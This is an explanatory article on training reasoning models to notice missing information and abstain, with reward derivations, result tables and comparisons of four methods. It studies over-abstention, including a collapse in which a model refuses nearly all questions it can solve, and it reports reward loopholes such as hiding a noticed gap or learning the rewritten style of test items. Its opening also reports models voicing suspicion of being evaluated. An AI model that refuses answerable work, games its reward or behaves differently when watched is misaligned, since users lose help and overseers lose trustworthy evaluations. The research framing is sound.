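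Nobody outside Anthropic can run Fable 5.1 without its reasoning, so outside testers can't make the cleanest comparison, which is between the model with reasoning and the same model without it. They can still vary the prompt and use matched pairs, but newer models may recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A school problem with a missing number and no surrounding context is obviously a test item. It would be safer to leave the number out of a realistic task, such as a school's stationery order, and check whether the model abstains as often there.

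## Training reasoning models to notice missing information and stop

Reasoning models often answer questions that lack a needed fact, partly because their training has usually rewarded guessing. In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. An abstention also scores 0, because it does not match the reference answer. A guess with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $q$ is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong.

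Now suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A guess earns $q-(1-q)\lambda$ on average, and abstaining wins when this is below zero:

$$\lambda > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q=0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so abstaining is better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a quarter of the reward for a right one. At exactly 0.25, 100 guesses would gain 20 points and lose 80 × 0.25 = 20.

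Solving for $q$ instead shows that, with a penalty of $\lambda$, the model should answer only when $q>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 4 sets it at 80%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered.

No number is right for the pencil problem with missing information, so $q$ is zero and any penalty for wrong answers favours abstaining. But the model still has to notice that information is missing, and training on complete problems does little to teach it to check. Developers therefore add problems with missing information to the training data.

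### When a penalty makes the model abstain on everything

The calculation assumes that the model decides separately for each question, which training does not guarantee. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a penalty for wrong answers. Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so by the formula, it should switch to abstaining at a penalty of about 2.3 (0.701/0.299). A run with a penalty of about 2.9 kept answering, possibly because the model's accuracy improved during training. With a penalty of about 9.4, both runs ended up abstaining on nearly every problem, although the model could solve most of them.

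Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a model of the same size on trivia, with enough hard questions that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 questions the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

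The researchers' explanation is that a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so losses on hard questions also reduce it on easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, training samples too few answers for it to learn that some would earn a reward. The usual safeguard, a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point, weakens for the same reason. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

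The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. A developer can check for this risk beforehand by calculating the average reward the model would get if it answered every question. A negative result is a warning sign. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer would average −0.5 points per question.

Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training and state a confidence $c$, then having software withhold low-confidence answers after deployment. The reward for the stated confidence is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when $c$ equals the model's true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train reasoning models with a similar score.

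The reward must also include a larger bonus for right answers. Without it, the model could earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. That would earn 1, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reported at 30% confidence, earns 0.79 on average.

### Penalising reasoning after the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their reward for a response is

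$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. If there is none, the last term is zero. These are the rewards for four possible responses to the gapped pencil problem:

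| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at sentence 12, abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, goes on to sentence 40, abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap, invents a box size | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, goes on to sentence 40, invents a box size | 0.13 |

The last two rows show a possible weakness, because a model that is going to invent a number gets a higher reward if it never mentions the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for a related loophole, in which the model delays mentioning the gap. The 4B models mentioned it at about the same point as before, and the 8B model mentioned it earlier.

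Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter. On unanswerable questions, the average trace fell to 591 tokens, less than half its earlier length. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain penalty on length shortened traces far more, to 243 tokens on unanswerable questions, but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

The method's advantage over rewarding accuracy alone is less clear, and the extra term mainly shortens the traces. On the AbstentionBench questions, excluding those that are subjective or rest on a false premise, the 4B models trained for accuracy alone abstained correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% under the new reward and 69% before training. The new reward preserved accuracy on answerable questions a little better (72% against 69%). On school maths, the accuracy-only reward did at least as well on both answering and abstaining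 in three of the four models.

The length of training also mattered. The researchers compared the final models with earlier checkpoints on 500 school maths problems:

| Model | Answered correctly, earlier | Answered correctly, final | Abstained correctly, earlier | Abstained correctly, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92.2% | 72.9% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 92.4% | 71.8% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
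| Qwen3 4B | 95.4% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled into Llama, 8B | 74.4% | 70.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |

The three smaller models lost about 20 points on answerable problems, while abstention rose by about 5 points in two of them and fell by 4 in the third. A developer who watched only the abstention rate would have kept the versions of Phi-4-mini and Nemotron that were worse for most uses. It is safer to save checkpoints often and score each one on both halves of a paired test.

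### Judging sufficiency before solving

In Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve method, the model must begin its trace by listing what the question provides, checking whether anything is missing, and writing a verdict of answerable or unanswerable. If the verdict is unanswerable, the model must end the trace immediately and abstain.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 1,091 examples that GPT-5.2 wrote in this format. Reinforcement learning follows, mostly on mathematics problems with and without missing premises. A response earns one point for following the format and one for acting on its own verdict. It earns another point for a right answer or a justified abstention, loses a point for abstaining on a complete problem, and gets nothing for a wrong answer. Failed responses also get a small adjustment for length.

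These values determine how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let $d$ be the chance that something is missing and $q$ the chance of solving the problem if it is complete. The format and consistency points are available either way, so abstaining earns $d-(1-d)$ on average and answering earns $(1-d)q$. Abstaining is better when

$$d > \frac{1+q}{2+q}$$

For a model that solves 90% of complete problems, the threshold is about 66%. The same rewards favor guessing on complete problems that are too hard for the model, since a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns −1. The method therefore trains a model to notice missing information, but not to abstain when it lacks the knowledge or skill to solve a problem.

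Gu and colleagues compared it with plain reinforcement learning on the third set of points alone, and with the check-first prompt:

| Model and measure | Untrained | Prompt only | Plain reinforcement learning | Judge-Then-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B: abstains on gapped problems | 18.6% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B: abstains on complete problems | 0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
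| DeepSeek distilled, 14B: solves complete problems | 91.8% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, 30B: abstains on gapped problems | 21.1% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3, 30B: abstains on complete problems | 0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 30B: solves complete problems | 97.5% | 94.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

Both trained models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they detected a gap, so their remaining failures came from not detecting one. The Qwen3 model already detected about 73% of gaps with the prompt alone, about the same as with the full method, which explains its small gain.

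Supervised fine-tuning alone made the models too cautious. Qwen3 then answered only 76.8% of complete problems, and reinforcement learning brought this back to about 95%. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

They also checked whether training on missing premises makes models worse at hard reasoning. After plain reinforcement learning, the two models solved 2 and 5 more of 450 contest problems within eight tries than before. These gains are too small to count as improvements, but they show no sign of harm. They did not run this check on Judge-Then-Solve.

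### Rewarding questions and conditional answers

Someone who left out the box size would usually rather be asked for it than simply hear that the problem has no answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* turns this preference into a reward, shown here with responses to the gapped pencil problem. The last column gives the points that the paper's own test awards for the same responses:

| Response | Training reward | Test score |
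|---|---|---|
| "How many pencils are in a box?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| "Half as many pencils as a box holds" | 0.6 | 75 |
| "The problem does not give enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| "Assuming 10 pencils in a box, 5" | −0.3 | 25 |
| "5" | −1.0 | 0 |

The researchers built 120,000 altered problems from a public set of mathematics problems. A language model mapped the steps of each solution, removed a condition the solution needs or made it vague, and rewrote the problem as fluent text. A check then discarded problems that still had an answer. When people labelled 556 candidates, 94.4% of the problems that the check accepted were unanswerable. At that rate, about 6,700 of the 120,000 would still have an answer, and training would penalize the model for giving it.

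Altered problems made up about 30% of the training data. On 274 new altered problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 51.7, compared with 48.7 for a version trained only to say "I don't know" and 8.7 for one trained only on complete problems. A model that always abstained would score 50, so it is unclear from the average how often the trained model asked a useful question. The gap over "I don't know" training was larger in a 14-billion-parameter model (57.2 against 49.4).

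The costs fell on ordinary problems. The 8B model's GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.9% after training on complete problems only and 88.0% after "I don't know" training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the share of altered problems:

| Share of altered problems | Score on altered problems | GSM8K accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
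| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Going from 30% to 50% added 9 points on altered problems and cost 8 on both standard tests.

### Giving credit to parts of a trace

The fourth method, from *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), addresses overthinking on answerable problems. A reasoning model often writes down several answers before it finishes. Suppose a model working on the complete pencil problem reaches the correct answer, 4, then reconsiders and ends with 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning marks the whole trace as a failure, including the correct work at the start.

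Their method, DASH, cuts the trace at each written answer. It gives credit to each stretch that leads to a right answer and penalizes each stretch that leads to a wrong one, with the penalty growing towards the end of the stretch. In the example, the work up to 4 gets a small amount of credit, and the reasoning from 4 to 8 gets the penalty. Each repeated confirmation of the same right answer gets less credit than the one before. The reference answer provides all the labels, so nobody has to mark individual steps.

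The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with segment credit on 16,500 mathematics problems. It averaged 59.5% accuracy on four hard mathematics tests, compared with 58.1% after the same training without segment credit and 55.7% before training. Adding the method to GRPO also improved two other models by 1.5 and 4.1 points. The Nemotron model's traces were no shorter than those from training without segment credit, but it gave up on an approach 41% less often.

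On hard problems, the original Nemotron model either finished in under 2,000 tokens and was right 88% of the time, or wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time. The problems it finished quickly were probably easier for it, so cutting the long traces at 2,000 tokens would not have produced right answers. But a limit near 10,000 tokens would have lost very few right answers. By that point the model is so unlikely to succeed that, by the earlier formula, abstaining is better even if the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.01.

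The training set contained no problems with missing information, so these results don't show whether the method works on them. A developer could try to extend the method by treating a statement that the box size is missing as a correct intermediate answer, then penalising any reasoning that leads from there to an invented number.

### Learning the look of altered problems

A trained model may abstain because a problem resembles the altered ones in its training data. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, the complete training problems kept their original wording, while a language model rewrote every altered one. For example, one original begins "Extend the square pattern of 8 black and 17 white square tiles", while its altered version is wordier and ends with a demand for a numeric value. A model could get much of the reward by recognising the rewritten style. The 274 test problems were made the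 same way, so they would not reveal whether it had done so. Putting the complete problems through the same rewriting step would remove this clue.

The irrelevant fact missing from QuestBench's incomplete problems creates a similar risk. A developer can test for both risks with complete questions that look incomplete, such as the one in which each pupil gets a quarter of a box.

Training on one kind of missing information may not help with another. When *Ask, Condition or Abstain* replaced its own altered problems with the same number of problems from another generator, which deletes one link in a chain of quantities, the score on its test fell from 51.7 to 15.4. Training on data from a third source gave 47.4, so some sets transfer well. The paper's method also beat "I don't know" training on two outside sets of unanswerable problems, by about 6 and 4 points. But all of these sets consist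 of word problems, and the paper acknowledges that artificial gaps may not resemble the vague questions people ask in practice.

A method designed to limit over-abstention can still abstain on many answerable questions. On a mixed set of questions, the Qwen3 4B model that Tsvilodub and colleagues trained abstained on 18.4% of the answerable ones. They also tested Liu and colleagues' method, which ends the trace when a probe judges the question unanswerable. It abstained on 33.3% of the answerable questions and caught slightly fewer of the questions that were missing information.

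### A system prompt alone

A developer should try a prompt before any of this training. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, telling the model to check first for missing information worked about as well as plain reinforcement learning. The prompt lowered accuracy on complete problems by 1 to 2 points more than reinforcement learning did, but it requires no data and a developer can remove it in a minute.

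The wording of the prompt matters. Asking the 8B Qwen3 model to express its uncertainty gave a score of only 9.6 on the 274 altered problems. A one-line instruction to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer worked much better. On UMWP, the version trained only on complete problems scored 8.8 out of 100 without that instruction, so at most 18% of its responses were abstentions or better. With the instruction, it abstained on 74%. The model trained to ask, condition or abstain reached 91% with the same instruction, so training still helped. The comparison does not show how often the instruction made either model abstain on complete problems.

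Tsvilodub and colleagues gave every model their warning prompt both before and after training, so the gains came on top of the prompt's effect. This makes the 14.7% stronger evidence for training. It also leaves some doubt about how well the trained models would do without the prompt, although a few exploratory variations gave similar results.

### Choosing a method

Whether to use this training depends first on how often real questions lack information. Compared with the prompt, Judge-Then-Solve raised the 30B Qwen3 model's abstention rate by 6.6 points on problems with missing information and by 4.1 points on complete ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions have a gap, the training would catch about 3 more gaps and cause about 39 more needless abstentions. It would reduce the combined number of missed gaps and needless abstentions only if more than 38% of questions had a gap. For the 14B DeepSeek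 model, where the training helped much more, the break-even share is about 17%.

Missing a gap and abstaining needlessly are rarely equally harmful. If missing a gap is ten times as harmful, as it might be when someone asks for a drug dose, the break-even shares fall to about 6% and 2%, and Judge-Then-Solve is a reasonable choice. In a tutoring program or a chat where the user can reply, the reward for asking is more useful, because a needless question wastes less of the user's time than a needless refusal. The penalty on late reasoning makes most sense for a developer who already gets acceptable abstention and wants to use fewer tokens. If the model's main fault is abandoning right answers on complete problems, segment credit is the only one of the four methods aimed at it.
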